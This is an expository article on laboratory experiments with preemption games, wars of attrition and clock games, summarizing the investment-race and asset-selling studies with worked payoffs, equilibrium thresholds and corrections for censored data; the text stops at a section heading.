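# Laboratory Experiments on Preemption and Timing Games

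## What timing games are and how they are tested

In a timing game, all players can take the same action, such as selling an asset, entering a market or launching a product, and each chooses only when to take it. Mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made the first extensive study of these games between 1948 and 1952, according to *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize* (Alpern and Howard, 2017). Economists and psychologists have since paid volunteers to play them in the laboratory.

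*Preemption games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2010) opens with the iron ore deposit at El Mutún, a remote site in Bolivia. Private investors had access to it from the 1980s, but it was so expensive to develop that nobody came forward for two decades. Commodity prices then rose, and in late 2005 the Brazilian company EBX took the opportunity ahead of rivals from China and India. An investor who moved in 1995 would have sunk a great deal of money into cheap ore, while one who planned to move in 2007 would have been too late. Because such an investment is irreversible, a player who moves early also gives up the chance that waiting might bring a better moment, which economists call the option value of waiting.

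### Preemption and attrition

In a preemption game, the player who moves first gains, so players move earlier for fear of being beaten. In a war of attrition, the player who holds out longest gains. *Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2008) follows an older textbook in treating the two as essentially the same game with opposite payoffs. A small invented example illustrates this. Two players each pick day 1, 2 or 3. The table shows the payoffs in euros for each day of the first move. If both players pick the same day, each receives the average of the two payoffs for that day.

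| Day of first move | Preemption game: first mover / other player | War of attrition: first mover / other player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 / 1 | 1 / 8 |
| 2 | 6 / 1 | 1 / 6 |
| 3 | 8 / 1 | 1 / 4 |

In the preemption game, the pot grows with time and the first mover takes most of it. A player who expects the rival to move on day 3 does best by moving on day 2, and one who expects the rival to move on day 2 does best by moving on day 1. Both end up moving on day 1 and get 2.50 each, although they could have had 4.50 each by waiting until day 3. In the war of attrition, the pot shrinks with time and the player who waits longer takes the larger share. Neither wants to move first, so both hold out until day 3 and get 2.50 each, although ending the game on day 1 would have given them 4.50 each.

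Changing a single payoff can switch people from one pattern to the other. In *Fight or Flight*, van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven (2022) had pairs of players watch a ten-second clock during which either could fight or flee, and varied only how much a player earned when the opponent escaped. When players earned less from the opponent's escape than from winning a fight, they acted after 0.27 seconds on average. When they earned more from the escape, they waited between 3.5 and 4 seconds.

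Many situations mix preemption and attrition. Steg (2015), in *Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, analyzes local advantages to moving first or second, which allow one game to contain both abrupt preemption and drawn-out attrition. Other situations fit neither type well. Stańczak and Struski (2026), in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, consider two shops that still hold stock bought before the wholesale price rose. Each shop earns money while it keeps its old price, and earns more once the other raises its price, but the last to raise its price risks running out of stock.

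### Equilibrium, randomness and private information

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the preemption game above, the equilibrium is for both players to move on day 1, since a player who waits while the other moves drops from 2.50 to 1. An equilibrium need not be good for the players. Rapsch (2025), in *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, lists climate change and war as outcomes that rational choices can produce even though everyone would prefer to avoid them.

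The quickest way to find the equilibrium here is backward induction, reasoning from the last date to the first. If nobody has moved by day 3, both players will move then and each get 4.50. A player who expects this prefers to move on day 2 and get 6. But if both players move on day 2, each gets only 3.50, so a player who expects that prefers to move on day 1 and get 4. Experimenters often study this reasoning with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger part of a growing pot or pass. Real players commonly pass for a while, which is one reason the game is still used.

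In some timing games, players cannot settle on a fixed date. Stańczak and Struski show that if both of their shops were known to change prices on the same date, either could gain by changing an instant earlier. Players must instead use a mixed strategy, a plan that picks the action at random with set probabilities so that rivals cannot predict it. For example, in a war of attrition with no last day, each further day might cost a player 1 and the prize might be 10. If the rival gives up with a probability of one in ten each day, staying one more day costs 1 and brings in 1 on average, so the player is indifferent between quitting and staying and is willing to randomize too.

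Private information is what one player knows and the others do not. A mining company, for example, knows its own cost of digging but only the range in which its rivals' costs lie. Players in Anderson, Friedman and Oprea's experiment are in the same position, and a strategy is a threshold, the value of the opportunity at which a player decides to move. The markup is the threshold minus the player's own cost, so a player with a cost of 60 who moves at 66 has a markup of 6. In Brunnermeier and Morgan's clock games, the private information is about time, because players learn at different moments that the time to move has come. Private information can also change during play, as in the patent races that motivate Hopenhayn and Squintani's *Preemption Games with Private Information* (2011), where competitors keep improving their innovations.

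Private information can rule out backward induction, which needs a last date that everybody knows. Brunnermeier and Morgan point out that a clock game has no such date. A standard complaint about centipede experiments, that players fail to reason backward, therefore does not apply to every timing game.

### Whether players see each other move

Game theorists borrowed some of their terms for timing games from duels. In a noisy duel, each player learns at once when the other has fired, while in a silent duel a player cannot tell whether the other has fired and missed. Alpern and Howard describe a version of the silent duel in which marksmen walk toward separate targets with one shot each, and the hit from the greatest distance wins. Walking closer improves a marksman's aim but raises the risk that someone else has already hit a target. They also interpret the game as a research tournament,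 in which entrants choose how hard a problem to attempt without knowing how the others have done.

In a noisy duel, a strategy specifies the distance at which to fire if the rival has not yet fired and how to respond if the rival fires first. A duelist who hears the rival miss can walk up to point-blank range and fire without danger. In a silent duel, the players cannot hear each other's shots, so a strategy is just a distance at which to fire, possibly chosen at random. Visible moves may also reveal private information, as when an investor who sells early gives away a private signal.

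Experimenters need to take some care to hide moves when players share a room. In pilot sessions, Brunnermeier and Morgan found that players who were not supposed to know when others sold listened for their mouse clicks. The researchers then had players sell by moving the pointer over a box without clicking, which solved the problem but led to some accidental sales when a pointer strayed.

### In the laboratory

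The mechanics of their experiment are fairly typical. Twelve Berkeley students at a time sat at terminals, and the computer sorted them into two new groups of six before each of 45 rounds. In each round, a price began at 1 and rose by 2 percent about every half second, and each player decided when to sell. Players earned a dollar for every 50 units of laboratory currency, and on average made $15.16 in a session of 50 to 80 minutes. In all, 192 students took part.

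Repeating the game lets people learn. In Brunnermeier and Morgan's experiment, choices varied a good deal in the early rounds, and they based their results on the last 25. But people who keep meeting the same opponents may tacitly agree to wait, so experimenters reshuffle the groups. Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, ran a war of attrition both with a new partner every round and with the same partner for six rounds, and found no significant difference in how long people held out.

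The story that players are told might matter too. Brunnermeier and Morgan presented their game as the sale of an overpriced asset so that students would understand it faster, and acknowledged that this framing could drive the results. *War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010) offers some reassurance. In its 3,800 games about leaving an overcrowded market, people behaved similarly whether the instructions described gains or losses.

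Computers also have to imitate continuous time. Van Leeuwen and colleagues divided their clock into steps of 200 milliseconds, about as long as a young adult needs to react to a light. The reaction lag, the shortest time in which a player can answer a rival's move, affects the incentive to move first. If a rival can answer instantly, jumping ahead gains almost nothing and both players can safely wait, but if the answer takes a while, jumping ahead is profitable. In *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, Calford and Oprea (2017) removed the lag and found very large differences between play in continuous time and in separate steps. As they reintroduced the lag and lengthened it, behavior moved toward that of the stepwise game. An experiment with quick responses may thus be a poor guide to rivals who need months to react, even if the two situations are otherwise the same.

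Experimenters must also choose whether people play live or commit to a date in advance. In Hörisch and Kirchkamp's war of attrition, some players watched their costs rise second by second and pressed a button to give up, while others entered a limit beforehand and the computer played it out. A perfectly rational player would face the same decision in both formats. Live players held out on average for about 82 percent of the equilibrium time, a clear shortfall, while those who committed in advance reached about 92 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from equilibrium. The margins of error of the two figures overlap, so this is only suggestive evidence that the format itself changes behavior.

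García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2020), in *Hot versus cold behavior in centipede games*, describe the wider question of how live ("hot") play compares with a plan made in advance ("cold") as a long-standing unresolved debate. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, think that the distortions from advance planning are well documented but their causes are poorly understood. They compare live play with two forms of planning across six games. The better format depends on the situation being modeled. Firms book maintenance crews and schedule promotions long ahead, as Stańczak and Struski note, and a date that is costly to change is more like a limit typed in beforehand than a button pressed during live play.

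### Moves that never happen

Live play systematically loses data because the first move ends the round. Suppose three players compete for one prize and plan to move after 6, 10 and 14 seconds. The first player moves at 6 seconds, and the other two never reveal their plans. The average observed move is therefore 6 seconds, while the average plan is 10. Repeating the experiment does not remove this bias, because the observed move is always the earliest of the three. This loss of data is called censoring. It also makes the observed times too short in a war of attrition, where the first player to quit ends the game and nobody learns how long the winner would have stayed.

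The remedy is to estimate the plans most likely to have produced such a record, given that the other two players would have moved some time after 6 seconds. In the main version of Brunnermeier and Morgan's game, the equilibrium wait after the private signal was 23 periods. The first three sellers in each group, whose sales ended the round, had waited about 7, 10 and 12 periods on average. After correction for censoring, the estimated wait was about 17. When the players' signals came closer together, the equilibrium wait was 5 periods. The observed waits of 4 to 7 periods were close to that, but the corrected estimate was 11. Such corrections depend on assumptions, here that all players aim for the same wait and miss it by a bell-shaped error, so their results should not be treated as direct observations.

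Experimental design can reduce the problem. According to the working-paper version of their study, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2008) hid rivals' moves until a round was over, so a player who had already lost still chose when to move. Rounds also ended at random, which cut off some choices. As a check, they looked separately at the quarter of the data from rounds in which the value had climbed highest, where only 7 of 456 choices were missing.

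### Too early by what standard

A move is early or late only relative to a standard, and researchers use at least three: the equilibrium, the best reply to the opponents a player actually faces, and the joint optimum, which is the timing that maximizes the players' total earnings. The same move can be early by one standard and late by another. For example, suppose that half the players in an experiment on the preemption game in the table move on day 2 and half on day 3. Against these opponents, moving on day 1 earns an average of 4, day 2 earns 4.75 and day 3 earns 2.75. A player who moves on day 2 is therefore late relative to the equilibrium (day 1), on time relative to the best reply (day 2), and early relative to the joint optimum (day 3).

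Most complaints about rushing compare the outcome with the joint optimum, the timing that maximizes the players' total payoff. Park and Smith (2009), in *Greed, Fear, and Rushes*, model an opportunity whose value grows, peaks at a "harvest time" and then declines, and they call a rush inefficient when it misses the peak. Their early rushes include American judges hiring clerks long before the end of the students' second year of law school, and a late one is the dotcom bubble, which burst in March 2000 although the underlying profits had peaked in 1999. A rush can miss the peak even when everyone is in equilibrium, so an inefficient rush doesn't show that anyone miscalculated. The joint optimum also counts only the players' payoffs, though customers may benefit from a product launched too early for its makers' own good.

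A player can depart from equilibrium without earning less. Anderson and colleagues calculated that the equilibrium strategy would have earned very slightly less against their actual participants than the average participant did. The best reply is the fairest test of an individual's judgment, but it requires knowing what opponents would have done, which censoring can hide. In the invented laboratory, a researcher who noted only the first move in each pair would record day 2 in three pairs out of four, and would estimate the advantage of day 2 over day 1 at 12.5 cents instead of 75.

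## Racing for a single prize when costs are private

When EBX took the opportunity at El Mutún, its rivals from China and India lost it. Anderson and colleagues modeled this kind of race as a game. Everyone sees the current value V of an opportunity, which moves up and down at random but tends to rise. Each investor knows only its own cost C of taking the opportunity. The first to invest earns V − C and the others earn nothing. The opportunity can also vanish at any moment, and then nobody earns anything.

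An investor in this game has reason to hurry because a rival might move first and because the opportunity might disappear. The second risk exists even without rivals, so it helps to begin with an investor who has none.

### The option value of waiting

A lone investor with a cost of 50 who sees the value reach 60 can invest now for a certain profit of 10, or wait for a possibly larger one and risk the opportunity vanishing. In one version of the experiment, the value rose or fell by 3 percent five times a second, with a 52.4 percent chance of rising each time. At each step the opportunity had a 0.7 percent chance of vanishing, so it lasted about 29 seconds on average.

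If the value rose smoothly at the same average rate, the investor would do best to invest at about 63, because beyond that point the expected growth no longer makes up for the risk of losing the profit. But the value fluctuates, and an investor who waits can invest if it climbs and stay out if it falls. Investing gives up this choice for good, so the investor should hold out for a larger profit. This option value of waiting raises the best threshold to 75.

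The general rule, which economists have known since the 1980s, is to invest when the value first reaches (1 + w) × C. The number w is the extra profit, as a share of the cost, that justifies giving up the option to wait. It equals 1/(β − 1), where

β = 1/2 − α/σ² + √[(α/σ² − 1/2)² + 2ρ/σ²].

Here α is the average growth rate of the value, σ measures how strongly the value fluctuates, and ρ is the rate at which opportunities vanish. In the version above, β is about 3, so w is 0.5 and an investor with a cost of 50 should wait until the value reaches 75. The experiment also had a slow-expiry version, in which opportunities lasted about 67 seconds on average and the value went up with probability 51.3 percent. In that version, β is about 2.25, so w is 0.8 and the same investor should wait until the value reaches 90.

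The number β also determines the probability that the value climbs from V to a higher level T before the opportunity vanishes, which is (V/T)^β. In the fast-expiry version, a value of 60 has a 51 percent chance of reaching 75. Waiting for a profit of 25 is therefore worth 12.8 on average, more than the 10 available at once. Waiting beyond 75 gains nothing, because holding out for one more point would raise the profit by 1/25, or 4 percent, and lower the chance of getting it by 3/75, also 4 percent.

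A lone investor loses more by moving too early than by moving too late by the same amount. In the fast-expiry version, an investor with a cost of 50 who starts with the value at 50 and waits for 75 earns 7.4 on average. The same investor averages 5.8 by moving at 60 and 6.9 by waiting for 90.

### What rivals change

Now suppose that three investors have access to the same opportunity, and that each one's cost is equally likely to be anything between 50 and 80. An investor who raises its threshold now also risks losing the opportunity to a rival with a lower one. Its expected earnings are its profit if it invests, multiplied by the chance that the opportunity lasts until then and the chance that neither rival invests first.

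Anderson and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium in which all investors use the same strategy. Each invests when the value reaches a threshold that rises with its own cost. The threshold has no simple exact formula, but (2C + 80)/3 is a good approximation, where C is the investor's cost. An investor with a cost of 50 invests at about 60, whereas a lone investor would wait until 75 or 90.

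| Investor's cost | Best threshold alone, fast expiry | Best threshold alone, slow expiry | Approximate equilibrium threshold with two rivals | Markup with two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 90 | 60 | 10 |
| 65 | 97.5 | 117 | 70 | 5 |
| 80 | 120 | 144 | 80 | 0 |

If we ignore expiry, 60 is the best reply for the investor with a cost of 50 when both rivals follow the rule. Neither rival moves below 60, so the investor wins for certain with a threshold of 60 and earns 10. With a threshold of 62, the investor earns 12 after a win, but wins only if both rivals have costs above 53. The chance of that is 81 percent, so average earnings are 9.7. At 66 the average falls to 7.8. An investor who ignored the competition and waited until 75 would win about one time in sixteen and earn 1.6 on average.

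The chance that the opportunity expires lowers the threshold slightly. At 60, waiting for one more point would raise this investor's profit by 10 percent, but it would also add a 10 percent risk from rivals and another 4 or 5 percent risk that the opportunity vanishes. The exact threshold is about 58 in both versions of the game. The versions differ only in how fast the value tends to rise and how long opportunities last, which matter little compared with the threat from rivals.

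An investor with a cost of 80 invests as soon as the value covers its cost, because its rivals almost certainly have lower costs and would invest first if it waited for a profit.

With n rivals, the approximation becomes (nC + 80)/(n + 1), which falls with each added rival, and the first rival lowers it most. For a cost of 50, one rival gives 65, well below the lone investor's 75 or 90. Two rivals give 60, and five give 55. The experiment tested only groups of three. Anderson and colleagues suspected that pairs might try to collude, as they have in other laboratory markets, and that larger groups would compete profits down to nearly zero.

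### The same problem as an auction

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. In the reverse version, contractors bid for a job, and the lowest bidder wins and is paid its bid. A contractor with a cost of 50 who bids 60 earns 10 if it wins. A higher bid would earn more if it won, but it would win less often.

This is the investor's problem, with the bid in place of the threshold. Anderson and colleagues showed that if opportunities never vanished, their formula for thresholds would become the formula for bids that the economist William Vickrey published in 1961. Vickrey's solution for three bidders is (2C + 80)/3. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber, among others, had already noted the equivalence. The investment game also resembles an auction in which the auctioneer slowly raises a fee until some contractor accepts the job. The value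 in the investment game corresponds to the fee, except that it sometimes falls and the opportunity may suddenly vanish.

The auction also explains where the formula comes from. An investor wins only if it has the lowest cost, so it can assume that it does. If its cost is 50, the two rivals' costs are then spread evenly between 50 and 80, and the lower of them is 60 on average. The investor should therefore move at the point where a rival with that average cost would just break even.

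As in a sealed-bid auction, an investor could choose its threshold at the start and never revise it. As the value rises and nobody invests, the investor learns that its rivals' costs are not among the lowest. The threshold already accounts for this good news, because it only matters if the rivals' costs are higher. The time elapsed and the path the value took to its current level don't affect the threshold either.

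In an auction, the buyer saves what contractors lose by undercutting each other, but in a race, no one in the game gains the profit that investors lose by preempting each other. An investor with a cost of 50 who starts with the value at 50 and moves at 60 earns 5.8 on average in the fast-expiry version and 6.6 in the slow one. Without rivals, it could have earned 7.4 and 10.7. In the slow-expiry version, the fear of rivals therefore reduces the opportunity's value to the lowest-cost investor by more than a third.

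### How the experiment worked

Anderson and colleagues recruited 72 undergraduates at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and assigned half to each version. In each session, players invested alone for ten rounds, then played 25 rounds in groups of three, which the computer reshuffled every round, and finally invested alone for ten more rounds. Players received a new cost between 50 and 80 every round.

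The screen showed the value as a jagged green line starting at 50 and the player's own cost as a horizontal red line. Players invested by pressing the space bar. The software blocked any attempt to invest below cost, so nobody could lose money. Players could not see their rivals' moves, so the reaction lag played no part. After each round, a table showed each group member's cost, the value and time at which each had tried to invest, and who had won. A point was worth 5 cents in rounds played alone and 15 cents in rounds with rivals, which kept the expected pay about equal. Players earned $19.56 on average.

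The researchers drew the costs, value paths and end times once for each version and reused them in every session. This made comparisons between players cleaner because everyone faced the same draws, but an unusual run of draws would have affected all 36 players in a version.

### What players did

Competition made people invest much earlier. According to the 2008 working paper, the median value at which players invested, adjusted for censoring, was about 66 or 67 with rivals in both versions. For players without rivals, it was about 80 in the fast-expiry version and 87 in the slow-expiry version. Both differences were statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

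The second prediction also held. Players without rivals waited for higher values when opportunities lasted longer, as they should, but players with rivals showed no significant difference between the versions. In the 2010 article, Anderson and colleagues reported the same pattern and concluded that competition "drastically lowers" the value at which investment occurs.

The investor with the lowest cost won roughly 80 percent of the time, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5 percent of the time. When the middle investor beat the lowest-cost one, the median gap between their costs was only 2.5 points, compared with an expected average gap of 7.5 points across all groups. So although investors varied a good deal in how long they waited, the opportunity rarely went to someone whose cost was much higher than the lowest in the group.

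The weakest result is the relationship between markup and cost. In equilibrium, investors with higher costs should accept smaller profits, with the markup falling by about one point for every three points of cost. But in the quarter of the data that was almost free of censoring, the markup barely changed with cost. Players seem to have aimed for about the same profit whatever their cost, which is a much simpler rule than the equilibrium strategy.

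High-cost players had little reason to think harder, though. In equilibrium, a player with a cost above 65 could expect to earn less than half a point (7.5 cents) per round, and one with a cost above 70 almost nothing. When the researchers gave more weight to choices with more money at stake, the markup did fall with cost, by 0.14 points per point of cost in the fast-expiry version and 0.25 in the slow one. The second figure is consistent with equilibrium, but it comes from only 163 choices, and a constant markup of about 5 fits nearly as well. In the 2010 article, Anderson and colleagues called the support for a falling markup "more qualified" than the support for their other predictions.

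The simple rule also earned almost as much as the equilibrium strategy. In simulations against two rivals who played the equilibrium strategy, the best constant markup was about 6.5 in the fast-expiry version and 7.5 in the slow one. Using it instead of the equilibrium strategy cost a player less than one cent per round, or less than 25 cents over all 25 rounds. Players therefore had little financial incentive to switch, and the experiment cannot show whether they would find the better strategy if the difference in earnings were larger.

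### Learning to hurry

Players' markups started at about 7.1 in the fast-expiry version and 7.8 in the slow one, close to their equilibrium values when everyone must use a constant markup (7.15 and 7.81). They then fell by about 0.11 and 0.22 points per round, respectively. If that decline was steady, they had reached about 4.4 and 2.7 by the last round with rivals. The best constant markup against the choices people actually made over the whole session was 7.5, so by that standard experience made players worse at timing.

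To find out why, Anderson and colleagues examined how players' markups changed after different kinds of disappointment. Players who lost to a rival cut their next markup by about 0.4 points for every point of profit they had missed. For example, a player with a cost of 55 who saw a rival invest at 65 had missed 10 points, and would lower the next markup by about 4 points. Winners could see from the table how much longer they could have waited before the next player moved, but they did not raise their markups significantly.

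Players lowered their markups after a loss but hardly raised them after a win, which may explain why markups drifted downward. Markups also fell by about 0.4 points after rounds in which the value never rose high enough for the player to invest. Those rounds were pure bad luck, and the players knew the odds, which the experimenters had written on a board. All these factors together explained only about 5 percent of the variation in how markups changed, so they are of little use for predicting what any one player would do next.

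### Moving early without rivals

The lone investors in this experiment also moved early, even though no rival could preempt them. A player with a cost of 65, the middle of the range, should have waited until 97.5 in the fast-expiry version and 117 in the slow one. The medians were much lower, at 80 and 87.

Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*, studied this problem with players who invested alone under four sets of conditions. The optimal premium for waiting was low in one, medium in two and high in one. When it was low, people invested on average at values close to the optimum. In the other three conditions they invested too early, although they waited longer where waiting was worth more. By the last 20 rounds, their thresholds had come close to the optimum.

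*A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, an earlier version of the study by Oprea, Friedman and Anderson, reports results from 69 players who each played 80 rounds, many more than the ten solo rounds that opened the preemption experiment. The players responded too weakly to differences in how much the value fluctuated and in how quickly opportunities vanished. This may be because people find it hard to see why fluctuation makes waiting valuable. In the example above, a player who considered only average growth would move at 63 instead of waiting until 75.

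Disappointment also shaped learning in these races, but here it taught investors to move sooner, because the stronger lesson came from losing to a rival. For investors playing alone, Oprea and colleagues found that players reacted reliably when they lost profit by investing too early. Their reactions to missed opportunities were stronger on average but varied more from person to person. Simulated players who learned this way ended up close to the optimum. Investing early is a useful lesson for someone without rivals, since the value may keep rising after the sale.

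The preemption experiment offers slight evidence that this second lesson carries over. In the slow-expiry version, the average value at which players invested alone fell from 95.9 before the rounds with rivals to 79.0 after them. Anderson and colleagues attributed the drop to the intervening competition, since people playing alone in the other study had learned to wait longer over time. But in the fast-expiry version, the average barely moved, from 80.9 to 80.5. Because all players in a version faced the same draws, the drop could also partly reflect the particular costs and value paths in the last ten rounds. A group that played alone for the whole session, with the same draws, would have shown whether competition caused the drop.

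### How much of the rush comes from rivals

The two experiments together show how much early movement rivals cause and how much occurs without them. The table compares the medians with the thresholds for a player with a cost of 65.

| Version | Best threshold alone | Median alone | Equilibrium threshold with two rivals | Median with two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expiry | 97.5 | about 80 | about 70 | 66 to 67 |
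| Slow expiry | 117 | about 87 | about 70 | 66 to 67 |

In the fast-expiry version, players with rivals invested about 31 points below the best threshold for a lone investor. People playing alone also invested too early, by about 17 points, so rivals accounted for the other 14. In the slow-expiry version, the gap was about 50 points with rivals and 30 without. Somewhat more than half of the early investment was therefore not due to competition. This estimate is rough because the medians pool players with many different costs. If we take 60 as the typical cost, the share that occurred without rivals falls to between two fifths and a half.

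Moving too early without rivals is a mistake, probably due largely to inexperience. The medians for lone players come from their first ten rounds, and the 80-round experiment suggests that most of this error would have faded with practice. The early movement that rivals cause is mostly a sensible response to the threat of losing everything, and it grew with practice. Rivalry would therefore probably explain most of the early movement among experienced players. Nerves may also have contributed to both kinds of early movement, as they may to early selling in clock games.

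People who already move early when alone have less room to speed up when rivals appear. In equilibrium, adding two rivals should have lowered the threshold for a cost of 65 by about 28 points in the fast-expiry version and 47 in the slow one, but the median thresholds fell by only about 14 and 20 points. A researcher who measured only this change would conclude that people respond too weakly to competition, even though their thresholds with rivals were close to equilibrium. A researcher who instead compared investors in a race with the best threshold for a lone investor would overstate the effect of competition, by attributing the whole gap to the race when part of it comes from people moving early even when alone.

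The experiment may also have understated how much players would rush, because the software did not let them invest below their cost. The worst they could do was accept a profit of zero. A company that fears a rival, however, may launch a product that does not yet cover its costs. The experiment could not have detected this kind of rush, which would be the most expensive.

The prize was also all or nothing, which makes the fear of losing as strong as it can be. Anderson and colleagues suggested an experiment in which the first investor would receive only part of the profit. Raising that share from a third to the whole would gradually change the game from one in which rivals do not matter to the full race. In many markets, the second or third company to arrive still earns something, so the pressure to move early should be weaker.

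## Moving after a private signal in clock games

Unlike the race for a single prize, a clock game can have several winners. Each player knows privately when the time to move arrived. An early version of Brunnermeier and Morgan's study gave the market for MP3 players as an example. The Diamond Rio was the early leader but never gained wide acceptance. Apple's iPod arrived later and soon displaced it, and Apple kept its lead thanks to smaller hard drives and an agreement to sell music legally. Companies that followed with similar devices took few customers from Apple. Each firm had to judge when the technology was ready without knowing whether its rivals had already reached the same judgment.

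### The rules

Six sellers each hold one unit of an asset. Its price starts at 1 unit of laboratory currency and rises by 2 percent every half-second period until the round ends. The asset's true value rises with the price at first, but in every period there is a 1 percent chance that the value stops growing for good. The sellers cannot see when this happens.

The six sellers learn at different times that the true value has stopped growing. The computer draws a separate delay of up to 90 periods for each seller, with every length equally likely. When the delay ends, the price on that seller's screen turns from red to green. All six sellers receive this signal within a span of 90 periods, called the window of awareness. A seller whose signal arrives in period 130 knows that the true value stopped growing between periods 40 and 130, but not how many of the other five sellers know it too.

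Each seller can sell once, at any time, with or without a signal. The round ends with the third sale. The three who sold receive the price at which they sold, and the other three receive the true value. Suppose the true value stopped growing in period 100, at 7.2 units. A seller who gets the signal in period 130 could sell at once for 13.1 units, or 26 cents. By period 153 the price is 20.7 units, or 41 cents, but a seller who waits that long gets only 7.2 units, or 14 cents, if three others have already sold. Anyone who sells before the true value stops growing earns less than the sellers who never sell.

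### Why everyone should wait equally long

In equilibrium, every seller waits 23 periods after the signal and then sells. If the other five do this and the round is still going when a seller's own 23 periods end, the chance that the rivals' third sale comes in the next period is about 2.7 percent. The seller would then receive the true value instead of the price, and by that time the true value is on average about a quarter of the price. A 2.7 percent risk of losing 74 percent is an expected loss of 2 percent, which equals the gain from one more period of growth. The expected loss is smaller than the gain before that point and larger after it.

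The best wait after a signal is the same whether the signal comes early or late in the round, because the chance that the true value stops growing is 1 percent in every period. A seller with a signal in period 300 therefore knows as much about the rivals as one with a signal in period 150. Both know that growth stopped within the last 90 periods, on average about 52 periods ago. The amounts at stake are much larger in period 300, but the percentage gains and losses are the same.

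Like Anderson and colleagues, Brunnermeier and Morgan solved their game by rewriting it as an auction. Each seller submits a price at which to sell, the three lowest offers win, and the losers receive a consolation prize equal to the unknown true value. The wait after the signal corresponds to the markup in the investment race. An investor with a higher cost had to accept a smaller markup in that race, but everyone in the clock game should aim for the same wait, so departures are easy to spot.

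### Why a wider window lengthens the wait

If the window of awareness shrinks from 90 periods to 50, the equilibrium wait falls from 23 periods to 5. In a narrower window, the signals and the sales that follow them are closer together. When a seller's wait ends, the chance that the rivals' third sale comes in the next period is about 4.5 percent instead of 2.7. Waiting one more period still gains only 2 percent, so the seller can accept that risk only if they would lose no more than about 45 percent of the price. The gap between the price and the true value grows every period, so the seller has to sell sooner.

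If all six received the signal at the same instant, each would try to sell just before the others, and nobody would wait. A wide window reduces this undercutting because no seller can tell when the others will move. In equilibrium, players also wait longer when more sellers can get out in time, and less when more players compete for the same number of places, though the experiment varied neither.

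### Why one visible sale should empty the market

Now suppose that every seller sees each sale as it happens. Before anyone has sold, a seller with a signal knows that the price is too high but does not know whether the others know it. The first sale reveals this to everyone, because in equilibrium nobody sells without a signal. The five remaining sellers now compete for two places. Anyone who planned to wait would lose to someone who waited one period less, so all five sell immediately, and the computer breaks the tie by picking two of them at random to receive the price.

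Seeing each other also changes how long sellers should wait before the first sale. The danger is now the first rival sale rather than the third. It comes sooner but does less harm, because a seller caught by it still has a two in five chance of getting the price. With a window of 90 periods, the earlier danger matters more, and the equilibrium wait falls from 23 periods to 14. With a window shorter than about 60 periods, the smaller harm matters more, and sellers who can see each other should wait slightly longer for the first sale than sellers who cannot.

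The number of players also matters more when sales are visible. In a very large group where half the players could sell in time, the equilibrium wait would still be between 19 and 20 periods if sales were hidden. It would be zero if sales were visible, because someone in a large group is always about to sell.

### What sellers did

Brunnermeier and Morgan ran 16 sessions, each using one of three treatments throughout. In Baseline, sales were hidden and the window was 90 periods. Compressed shortened the window to 50 periods. Observable kept it at 90 but announced every sale to the whole group. The table compares equilibrium predictions with averages from the last 25 rounds, all in periods. Duration is the time from when the true value stops growing to the third sale.

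| | Baseline | Compressed | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| First seller's wait after the signal, equilibrium | 23 | 5 | 14 |
| First seller's wait after the signal, observed | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Duration, equilibrium | 62 | 26 | 28 |
| Duration, observed | 43.3 | 26.5 | 32.3 |
| Time between first and second sale, equilibrium | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Time between first and second sale, observed | 23.5 | 18.6 | 4.2 |
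| Time between second and third sale, equilibrium | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Time between second and third sale, observed | 15.5 | 8.7 | 1.9 |

The treatments mostly differed in the expected direction. Rounds lasted longest in Baseline, and the differences from the other two treatments were statistically significant even with each session counted as a single observation. First sellers also waited longer in Baseline than in Compressed. They were predicted to wait 9 periods longer in Baseline than in Observable, but the difference was only 0.4 periods and far from statistically significant.

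Censoring makes the first seller's wait a poor guide to how long the whole group intended to wait, especially if some people are less patient than others. In the 2006 version of the study, Brunnermeier and Morgan reported that some students sold systematically earlier than others, which may also explain why the second sale in Baseline came so long after the first.

The corrections for censoring described earlier raised the estimated wait to 17 periods in Baseline, which is shorter than in equilibrium, and 11 in Compressed, which is longer. The reported standard errors are 5.3 and 7.5 periods, so neither estimate differs reliably from equilibrium. With errors that large, the two estimates would not differ reliably from each other either, yet Brunnermeier and Morgan reported a difference significant at the 1 percent level. Because the reported figures are inconsistent, the corrected waits are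 best treated as rough.

Selling too soon also cost very little. Against five rivals who all wait 23 periods, a seller who waits 17 gives up about half a percent of average earnings, and one who waits only 7 gives up about 3 percent, which is less than one cent for a signal in period 130. When rivals wait 10 periods, the best wait is about 16, so others' early selling doesn't justify selling equally early. But the gain from waiting longer is small, and a player could easily have missed it.

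Slight risk aversion would have a similar effect. If doubling a sum of money raised its value to the sellers by 87 percent instead of 100, the equilibrium wait in Baseline would drop to about 16 periods, close to the corrected estimate. In Compressed it would drop to about 4, which fits the observed waits but moves the prediction further from the corrected estimate of 11.

### How strongly sellers followed a visible sale

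Making sales visible had the largest effect in the experiment, reducing the gap between the second and third sales from almost 8 seconds in Baseline to about one second in Observable. Still, the second seller took about two seconds to follow the first, although half a second is ample time to react to a change on a screen. Brunnermeier and Morgan attributed the weaker herding after the first sale to the possibility of mistakes.

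In equilibrium, the first sale proves that the price has passed the true value. In the laboratory, it could also come from an accidental mouse movement or from a student who sold without a signal. In more than a tenth of the Observable rounds, three students had sold before the true value even stopped growing. A student without a signal who saw somebody sell had good reason to hesitate, and waiting two seconds only slightly reduced the chance of getting out.

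Visible sales do not seem to have caused these premature endings, because the share was also above 10 percent in Baseline, where players could not follow one another's sales. It was below 5 percent in Compressed.

### Selling without a signal

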